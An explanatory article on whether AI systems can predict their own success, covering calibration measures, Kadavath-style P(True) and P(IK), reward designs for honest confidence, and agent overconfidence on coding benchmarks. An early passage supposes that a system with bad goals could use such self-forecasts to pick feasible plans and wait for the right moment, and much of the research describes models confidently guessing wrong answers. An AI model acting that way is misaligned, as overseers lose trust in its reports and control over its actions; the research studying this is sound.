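# What AI systems know about their own abilities, and whether that knowledge makes them safer

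## What it means for an AI system to know its own abilities

Capability self-knowledge is an AI system's ability to predict its own success or failure on particular questions and tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example. A software engineer wants a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, edits them and runs commands on its own, to fix an error in a login service. Before the agent starts, she asks how likely it is to succeed, and the first estimate is 72%. Midway through the work, another agent reviews the progress and estimates 78%. Once the patch (the proposed change to the code) is complete, a reviewing agent gives 92% and another, told to look for flaws, gives 85%, but the patch fails.

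If the agent's estimates of its chances of success were reliable, the engineer could keep the jobs it would botch, and the agent could admit when it was unsure. A system with bad goals could use the same estimates to choose plans it could carry out and to wait until an attempt was likely to work. How much of this knowledge do current AI systems have, and can people get the benefit without the risk?

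One failed patch does not show that an agent was wrong to give the repair a 72% chance of success. If its estimates are accurate, it should fail at about 28 of every hundred repairs it rates at 72%. Judging self-knowledge therefore takes many tasks, some statistics, and care about exactly what the agent is estimating.

### Confidence, forecasts and situational awareness

A system can estimate probabilities about the world without estimating anything about itself. The language models in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) read evidence and estimated whether scientific hypotheses were true. A weather program that gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow does something similar. Such a program can be excellent at forecasting and still have no way to estimate whether something it has produced, such as a written bulletin, contains a mistake.

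After-the-fact confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that an answer or piece of work it has already produced is correct. For a yes-or-no question, this is nearly the same as its uncertainty about the world, since a system that gives rain a 70% chance also gives its answer "rain" a 70% chance of being right. The two differ when the output is an essay or a patch, because grading that output is a separate task.

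An advance forecast is an estimate, made before an attempt, of how likely it is to succeed. A program that searches for the factors of a very large number can multiply its candidates together afterwards and be certain whether they are right. Before the search, it may have no basis for estimating whether it will find any factors within the hour. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point out that most earlier work on language models measured confidence after the answer. They argue that the forecast matters more where failure has serious consequences, because the system then has to know when not to act, and because even attempting a long task uses time and resources.

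Some tasks are impossible for any agent, while others are possible but too hard for a particular agent. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Recognizing that this request is impossible requires knowledge of the task. Recovering the five records is feasible, but an agent may still fail, and predicting that failure requires knowledge of the agent. It also requires knowledge of what the paper calls the harness, which is the prompts, control flow and stopping rules around the model. The same model has different abilities in a worse harness, so a forecast of success applies to the model and harness together.

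A system can know its own abilities without situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge that it is an AI model and of the circumstances in which it runs. Imagine a program that labels medical scans and has an extra output that estimates the chance that each label is correct. Engineers trained this output on the record of the program's past successes and errors. When a scan is blurred, the program estimates a 30% chance that its label is correct and passes the scan to a radiologist. It predicts its own success fairly well, but nothing inside it represents the fact that it is a program or that someone may be testing it.

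Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, require three things of a situationally aware model. It must know in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, be able to recognise which of those stages it is in, and know that these facts apply to itself. They illustrate the last condition by imagining that Brad Pitt wakes up with extreme amnesia and reads that the actor Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. They judged that models at the level of GPT-3, trained only to predict text, had at best a weak form of situational awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading models as starting to show instances of it reliably, but defines it more loosely, as a model's ability to access and use information about itself or its deployment context.

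"Information about itself" is loose enough to include capability self-knowledge, and terms are used just as loosely elsewhere. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys related research on "metacognition", the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, and finds no consensus on what the word means for a language model. Situational awareness and capability self-knowledge are still worth distinguishing, because a system can have plenty of the first and little of the second. *Self-Awareness*, a taxonomy drafted at OpenAI in July 2022, describes a hypothetical system called HelperBot that has a store of facts about HelperBot and acts on them as facts about itself. But it has no direct access to its own inner workings, so it cannot directly tell whether it knows the answer to a given question.

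In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. They identified with the right family but did not know their tier or version. Recent models also underestimated their own capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 belong to very different tiers but gave themselves similar scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a summary measure of general ability. Letting the models test themselves with code and web access barely changed their estimates. Variengien labels these quick experimental results. A general index also doesn't predict performance on a particular job, so a model could misjudge its overall level and still know which jobs it can do.

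### P(True), P(IK) and P(IS)

Three pieces of notation recur in the research, and they differ in what the estimator has in front of it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, work with P(True) and P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea to longer jobs with P(IS), "I succeed". Written out:

P(True) = P(answer *a* is correct, given question *q* and answer *a*)

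P(IK) = P(model *M* answers *q* correctly, given question *q*)

P(IS) = P(an agent built on *M* succeeds at task *t*, given information *I*)

P(True) is the probability that a model puts on the option "True" rather than "False" when it is given a question and one proposed answer. The answer usually comes from the model itself, but the definition doesn't require this, and language models typically have no explicit way to tell their own words from words that someone else supplied. Kadavath and colleagues therefore class P(True) as a question about the world.

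P(IK) is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated without seeing a proposed answer. It assumes the model answers at "unit temperature", meaning that it draws each next word at random with exactly the probability it assigns to that word. The same question can then get different answers on different tries, so if 20 of 30 sampled answers are right, P(IK) should be two thirds. It also depends on the rest of the prompt, and should rise for an obscure trivia question when someone pastes in an article that contains the answer. Kadavath and colleagues regard estimating P(IK) as a question about the model, since different models know different things, although they concede that a model could also do well at it by learning which questions are hard in general. A high P(IK) also doesn't require the model to understand the question. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave them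 the example of a request to name a composite number (the product of two smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. A model that picks whole numbers at random will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75 even if it has no idea what a composite number is.

What P(IS) measures depends on the information in *I*. If *I* holds only the task description and the existing code, P(IS) is an advance forecast. If *I* also includes the finished patch, P(IS) is after-the-fact confidence in that patch. The 72%, 78% and 92% in the login repair are all values of P(IS), each with more information in *I* than the last. The "I" in "I succeed" is also a little loose, because the agent that makes the estimate and the agent that does the work share the underlying model but can have different instructions and see different things.

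### Measuring the estimates

Suppose a system faces *N* tasks. For each task i, it estimates its probability of success, pᵢ. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a system states and how often it succeeds. A perfectly calibrated system solves 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. Researchers often summarize miscalibration as an expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort the estimates into bins, take the absolute gap between the mean estimate and the success rate in each bin, and average the gaps across bins.

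Overconfidence is cruder. Barkan and colleagues define it as the average predicted success rate minus the actual one:

overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

A positive value means that the system overestimates its success rate overall. A value of zero does not guarantee calibration. Suppose a system estimates a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and 10% on the rest, but solves half of each group. Its overconfidence is zero, yet its estimates don't help predict which tasks it will solve.

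Discrimination is how well the estimates separate the tasks the system will solve from those it will fail, whatever their average level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Its plain meaning is easier than its name. Pair every success with every failure, and count the pairs in which the success got the higher estimate. With *S* successes, *F* failures, *W* correctly ordered pairs and *T* ties,

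AUROC = (W + T/2) / (S × F)

AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) equates it with the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic, an older test of whether one group tends to score above another. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so they do not have to be probabilities. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) computes it directly from language models' ratings of their own confidence, effort and ability on a scale of 1 to 10.

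The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is attractive because a system gets its best expected score by reporting its real chance of success. If that chance is 0.7 and the system reports q, its expected score is (q − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3, where lower is better. This is lowest at q = 0.7, but it is still 0.21 there because the outcome is uncertain.

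The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score as a whole breaks up along similar lines. With r for the overall success rate, and in the form that Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out,

Brier = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

where

calibration error = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − f(pᵢ))²

resolution = (1/N) Σ (f(pᵢ) − r)²

base-rate uncertainty = r(1 − r)

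Calibration error here is the squared gap between the success rate the system claims and its actual success rate. Resolution is higher when the system's estimates vary with its actual success rate, so a system that gives the same number every time has none. Base-rate uncertainty is the score a system would get by always giving the correct base rate, r. Siegert therefore treats it as the benchmark a useful forecast has to beat. A forecast beats it only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error.

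Resolution is similar to discrimination, but it ignores whether the higher confidence goes to the tasks the system solves or the ones it fails. A system that gave 10% to everything it solves and 90% to everything it fails would have the highest possible resolution and an AUROC of 0. Base-rate uncertainty also complicates comparisons between systems. A system that fails at 95% of its tasks can give 5% every time and get a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent but reflects no ability to tell one task from another. Kadavath and colleagues encountered this with small models on programming problems, where a low Brier score was easy to get because nearly every attempt was wrong.

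### Two systems and ten tasks

Two hypothetical systems each solve five of ten tasks. System A gives its chance of success as 50% on every task, while System B gives 95% on the five it solves and 90% on the five it fails.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 50% | 92.5% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 42.5 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.406 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.25 |
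| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.406 |

A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every task the same probability, so all 25 of its success–failure pairs are ties. B ranks every success above every failure, but it gave each of the five failures a 90% chance of success, and each of those forecasts adds 0.81 to its total Brier score. A is clearly the better forecaster by Brier score.

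Suppose each success earns a dollar and each failure loses one, so a task is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 50%. If B acts on its own numbers, it attempts all ten tasks and makes no profit. With a cutoff of 92%, it attempts exactly the five tasks it can do and earns five dollars. No cutoff helps A, because it would attempt either all ten tasks or none, and the profit is zero either way.

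The same thing happens in real tests, sometimes with the error in the opposite direction. In the tests on scientific hypotheses, Qwen3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses better than chance, but their Brier scores were worse than a constant estimate of 50% would have received. The problem was mostly poor calibration, because the models were underconfident. Platt rescaling, which uses cases with known outcomes to fit a smooth curve from old estimates to new ones, corrected most of this. It did not change discrimination, because it kept the estimates in the same order.

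B still needs outside help. Someone must have kept a record of its results to learn that the threshold belongs between 90% and 95%, and that threshold must remain correct when the tasks change. The ordering may fail first. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, the calibration of models given extra training in forecasting carried over to an unfamiliar domain, but their discrimination did not.

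## Knowing whether an answer is right

Research on whether a language model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones largely starts with Kadavath and colleagues, who tested four models at the AI company Anthropic in 2022. The largest had 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All four had only been pretrained, meaning they had learned to predict the next word of a huge body of text.

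"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" begins with multiple-choice questions. When the options are labeled (A), (B) and (C), the probability that a model gives each letter as its next word can serve as its confidence in that answer. By this measure, the largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and calibration generally improved with size. The model had to see the options first, because otherwise it could split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer.

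A model can be calibrated across a list of options without being able to tell whether any of them is right. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. The largest model chose that option too rarely, and 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't help.

P(True) works without a list of options. The researchers had the model answer a question in its own words, then showed it that answer in a second prompt and recorded the probability it gave to "True".

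Models judged their own answers badly when the prompt contained no examples, and P(True), the probability they gave that an answer was correct, was typically near 50%. Adding twenty worked examples helped, mostly by improving calibration and less by improving discrimination. With these examples, answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, on tasks that included trivia, arithmetic and short programs. This advantage grew with model size, which suggests that the models' ability to check answers was improving faster than their ability to produce them.

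Models had particular difficulty judging their own answers. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. This makes sense, because a model's own mistakes are answers that seemed plausible enough for it to write.

The model can also be shown more of its own attempts before it judges an answer. Suppose it is asked five times for the third US president and answers Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each. It then sees all five answers before judging whether "James Monroe" is right. This improved its estimates significantly on short answers, but less on programs and worked math solutions. One likely reason is that correct short answers tend to match each other, while two correct programs may share almost no lines.

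### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question, without giving it an answer to check. They added an output that turns the model's internal state at the end of the question into this probability. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, and for each answer added a copy of the question to the training data, labeled "I know" if the answer was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong. The model minimizes its average error on those copies by predicting the share of answers that were right. The researchers also tried having the model state its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

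On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated. The table shows how it did on other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks listed.

| Task | AUROC, trivia training | Brier, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier, four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
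| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

A model trained only on trivia could rank arithmetic problems very well by its own chance of solving them, but the probabilities it gave were poorly calibrated. This is the opposite of the forecasting models, whose calibration carried over to an unfamiliar domain while their discrimination did not. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model's ranking and calibration were both poor. It gave nearly every passage a low P(IK), and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving 50% every time.

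When trained only on trivia, the model was mostly underconfident on new tasks. The broader training improved its calibration on GSM8K, which was still new to it, but left it overconfident there, so no fixed correction would have worked for both versions.

P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant information, although the training had used questions without source material. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18% without any source and 78% with a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame above the question. Short articles raised P(IK) more than long ones, presumably because the answer was easier to find.

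Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. P(IK) generally rose as the prompt revealed more of a worked solution. Faulty solutions written by the model itself produced a lower P(IK) than correct ones, but still partly fooled the model. Solutions to a different problem lowered P(IK). The model had therefore learned more than which trivia topics it was good at, though it could still have been judging how hard a question is for any model.

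### What later training does to confidence

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities because the loss at each step is −log of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If a model gives 90% to words that turn up 70% of the time, it can reduce its loss by lowering those probabilities, so training tends to remove the error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this argument.

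Chatbots then go through further training. In preference training, people compare a model's answers, and developers use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to move the model towards the answers people prefer. This changes what the probabilities mean. Suppose that (A) has a 70% chance of being the right option and (B) 30%, and that a right answer earns 1 point. A model that picks (A) with probability x expects

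0.7x + 0.3(1 − x)

which is highest at x = 1. The reward-maximizing model always picks (A), so the probability of the letter no longer shows how likely the answer is to be right.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the two charts that show this change.

Sometimes this damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues saw very poor calibration in an Anthropic model after preference training, and largely fixed it on three tests with a single change. They raised the temperature to 2.5, which means dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. With two options, this turns 99% into about 86% and 90% into about 71%, and keeps the estimates in the same order. The training had exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying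 the information in it. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways this change could not fix.

### Guessing and abstaining

Even a calibrated model can make things up. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

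A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can only learn the date from text that mentions it. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the model's error rate for such facts. For example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A finished chatbot could still say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how developers grade it. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing is therefore better even when the question is about a birthday, where p may be 1/365.

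Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs λ points. Then

expected score of guessing = p − λ(1 − p)

The expected score from guessing is above zero only when p > λ/(1 + λ), where p is the probability of being right and λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. An examiner who wants guessing to be worthwhile only above a confidence t sets λ = t/(1 − t). A penalty of 1 point puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%.

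| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Abstaining scores 0 in every column, so a model that is 60% sure should answer when the penalty is 1 and abstain when it is 9.

Over a whole exam, the penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, two models might each be able to reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. With no penalty, the second model scores 64 and the first scores 60. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the second model's score drops to 28, while the first still scores 60.

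Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks used right-or-wrong grading, including SWE-bench, in which models repair real software. The tenth, WildBench, could still give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer with invented facts. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in their instructions, because a few specialist hallucination tests would have little effect while so many others reward guessing. A single model can then do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough.

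The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues infer the effect from the incentive, without training models under both grading systems. A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A survey by Liu and colleagues cites Simhi and others, who found highly confident hallucinations across many models and tasks. If a model gives a false answer a 95% chance of being right, even a 9-point penalty will not make it abstain.

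### Rewarding honest probabilities

Training offers a more direct test, because researchers can change the reward and see what happens to the model's confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model, and trained one copy with the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained a second copy to state its confidence as well, with a reward that depended on both. For each question, the second copy's training went as follows:

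1. The model reasons in writing and gives an answer.
2. It writes an analysis of how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence, q, between 0 and 1.
3. A program checks the answer and sets c to 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong.
4. The model receives the reward R = c − (q − c)².
5. It does all this 32 times, and reinforcement learning makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

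The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer with 100% confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with 100% confidence earns −1. If the answer's real chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

E[R] = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so adding a point for a right answer preserves the Brier score's incentive to state confidence honestly. Scoring rules with this incentive are called proper. If p is 0.6, the model earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% confidence and only 0.20 by stating 100%. Under the usual reward, it earns 0.6 on average whatever confidence it states.

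The p² term should also keep the model giving the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would allow a model to become perfectly calibrated by giving nonsense answers and putting 0% on each, a criticism Damani and colleagues make of two earlier training methods. With their own reward, nonsense earns 0 and a real attempt with an honest probability earns p².

Some proper scoring rules would break this. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest model expects

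p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is about −0.19 when p is 0.5. The model would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong, put 0% on it and collect 0. A larger reward for correctness only pushes the problem down to lower values of p. The proof that calibration and accuracy go together requires a bounded penalty, and the logarithmic score has no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake.

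The main experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. Damani and colleagues deleted one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked facts it needed. They then tested both copies on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions that they had not used in training.

| | Usual reward | Reward with calibration |
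|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: expected calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA: Brier score | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Other tests: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other tests: expected calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other tests: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Other tests: Brier score | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy. The results for the model trained with the usual reward are consistent with it stating 100% confidence nearly every time. Its calibration error on HotpotQA equals its error rate, 37%, and its AUROC is no better than guessing.

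That model still contained useful information about whether its answers were right. Damani and colleagues also averaged the probabilities it gave to the words of its own answers. On HotpotQA, these averages had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method they tried, although the probabilities were much too high. On math problems, the AUROC fell to 0.52. Such a model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before it writes the final version, so it gives those words high probabilities whether or not the answer is right.

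Even before either kind of training, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B was badly calibrated when asked to state its confidence, with a calibration error of 0.53 on HotpotQA. The good calibration of pretrained models on the probabilities they give to lettered options therefore need not extend to the percentages they write down. Training with the usual reward lowered this error on HotpotQA, probably because accuracy rose while confidence stayed high, but raised it from 0.40 to 0.46 on the unfamiliar tests.

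Most of the gain came from the new reward, and the written analysis of uncertainty contributed less. Writing the analysis lowered the calibration error of the model trained with the usual reward only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA, while the model trained with the new reward reached 0.09 without it.

Training on math problems gave similar results. Calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy barely changed. In the math experiment, a separate classifier that judged the first copy's answers was as well calibrated as the new method and better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), but it did worse on unfamiliar tests.

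Discrimination improved less than you would expect from the calibration figures. A model that gave 62% confidence on every HotpotQA question would have a Brier score of about 0.235, not much worse than the new method's 0.21. Damani and colleagues also say that the error on unfamiliar tests often remained high in absolute terms. On those tests, the model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

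### Factual errors and abstention in late 2026

Current public figures for the strongest models mostly measure whether the models abstain when they should. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions whose net score is the percentage a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore equals the credit for a right one, so answering is worthwhile when the model is more than 50% confident.

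Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the benchmark, reported in November 2025 that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

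Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not get right, which include those it declines or answers only in part. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, 68%. Combining these figures with the net scores gives approximate breakdowns for both models:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
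|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Net score, penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Net score if the penalty were 9 | about 18 | about −130 |

Fable 5.1 gets more questions right, but on about two thirds of the rest it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. It may still be the better choice for someone who can easily check its answers. The last row is hypothetical, since either model might abstain more often if its instructions stated a heavier penalty for wrong answers. These totals also can't show whether Fable 5.1 overestimates its chances of being right or is willing to answer at lower confidence. Benchmarks with several stated confidence thresholds, as Kalai and colleagues propose, could distinguish between these explanations.

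A low hallucination rate isn't enough to show self-knowledge, because a model that always said "I don't know" would score 0%. On the original test, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Martindale (2026) reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that Carbon was the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a lower rate, 4%, on the revised test. Argon's net score is not among the top three, which means it got fewer than half the questions right.

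Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the model in 2026, reports that on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy (right answers minus wrong ones) was slightly lower, so the extra answers were right about half the time at best.

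Models sometimes get even easy questions wrong. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). An accurate P(IK), the probability a model assigns to knowing the answer, would reflect this inconsistency.

Models are not asked to state a probability in any of these tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as part of honesty, but its definition of calibration includes not guessing when confidence is low, which is abstention. Strong models did state probabilities in the tests on scientific hypotheses, and they were underconfident.

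## Forecasting success on longer tasks

When a model grades a trivia answer, the answer already exists, but when a coding agent estimates its chance of repairing a program, most of what will decide the outcome hasn't happened yet. The agent still has to find the faulty file, choose an approach, notice its mistakes and decide when to stop, so it has to predict its own behavior as well as judge the task's difficulty.

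A small error in an agent's estimate of its reliability on each step can produce a large error in its forecast for the whole task. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability s. The chance of finishing is s³⁰, which is 74% if s is 0.99 and 40% if s is 0.97. An agent that believes s is 0.99 when it is 0.97 would overestimate its chance of finishing by 34 percentage points.

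Mistakes matter less in real jobs, because agents can recover from them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) draws on 2,620 agent runs in which people labeled every step as correct or incorrect. Software agents tended to miss their own errors but recover anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed the problem. Agents that used a computer the way a person does tended to notice their errors but stayed stuck without such feedback. A forecast therefore also needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to recover.

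Luck also limits how accurate forecasts can be. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on unfamiliar software, coding agents attempted each task five times. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks, but on all five attempts for only 15. For Claude Opus 5.5, the numbers were 47 and 9. Even a forecaster that knew each task's exact chance of success could not tell which attempts would succeed. If half the tasks had an 80% chance of success and the rest had 20%, its AUROC would be only 0.8. An AUROC of 0.6 on long tasks is still poor, but the best achievable score may be well below 1.

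### Why confidence midway predicts so little

The gap between forecasting and grading is easiest to see when an agent states its confidence at every step. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) answered difficult research questions, using up to 80 tool calls to search the web and read pages. Their final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities averaged more than 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

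Part of the reason is that agents abandon the approach their early confidence estimates were based on. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence was 70% on its first search and 55% on its fourth, after two changes of direction, but these figures mostly applied to searches it was about to drop. Its confidence rose to 95% when it found a page on Francis L. Bartels, the right answer.

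Li and colleagues detected at least one such switch in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome before the last switch, but five steps after it the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Switching probably doesn't fully explain the late rise in AUROC, which also appeared on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers detected switches in only 37% of runs there, although their keyword search missed some.

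Combining several measures of uncertainty didn't improve the early predictions. Letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low worked better than interrupting it midway. This makes sense for research questions, where a failed attempt wastes little more than time and computing power, but it wouldn't help if the agent's first attempt could delete a customer's data.

### Overconfidence on coding tasks

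Barkan and colleagues tested forecasts on short tasks before moving to long ones. They gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. For each task, a model first estimated its probability of success, then wrote the program in response to a separate prompt. The models ran without hidden reasoning, since they could otherwise have solved the task before giving a forecast.

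Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could still rank the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance (as measured by AUROC), but within the Llama and GPT families the more capable models were no better at this. Only the Claude models showed a trend of improvement. Their overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and their AUROC appeared to rise. Most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so some of this trend may be the Claude models catching up with the others.

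To test longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues gave agents 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task, a limit it rarely reached. It estimated its probability of success after every call and again after submitting its work. The study tested ten configurations, five using OpenAI models and five using Anthropic models, and some were the same model with reasoning on and off.

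Most models' forecasts did not improve as the agents became familiar with each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after the work than after the first tool call in only four of the ten cases.

The Sonnet models first got better at ranking tasks by how likely they were to solve them, then got worse than they had been at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which opened a gap between those and the tasks they would fail. Confidence on the failed tasks rose slowly but kept rising, and the gap shrank. Several of these models ranked their results much better when they looked back at the work after submitting it.

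Barkan and colleagues also expected reasoning models to do better, because training in reasoning might reward a model for noticing its own mistakes. The reasoning models (o1, GPT-5.1, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5) did about as well as or worse than the others on both overconfidence and discrimination.

### Before, during and after a repair

The failed login repair at the start comes from a study that compared estimates made with different amounts of information. Kaddour and colleagues chose 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical repair changes about 107 lines across four files. One agent estimated the chance of success before the work, when it could read the code but not run or change anything. Another agent built on the same model made an estimate afterwards, when it could see the finished patch and the modified code. In a variation of this review, the researchers told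 the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

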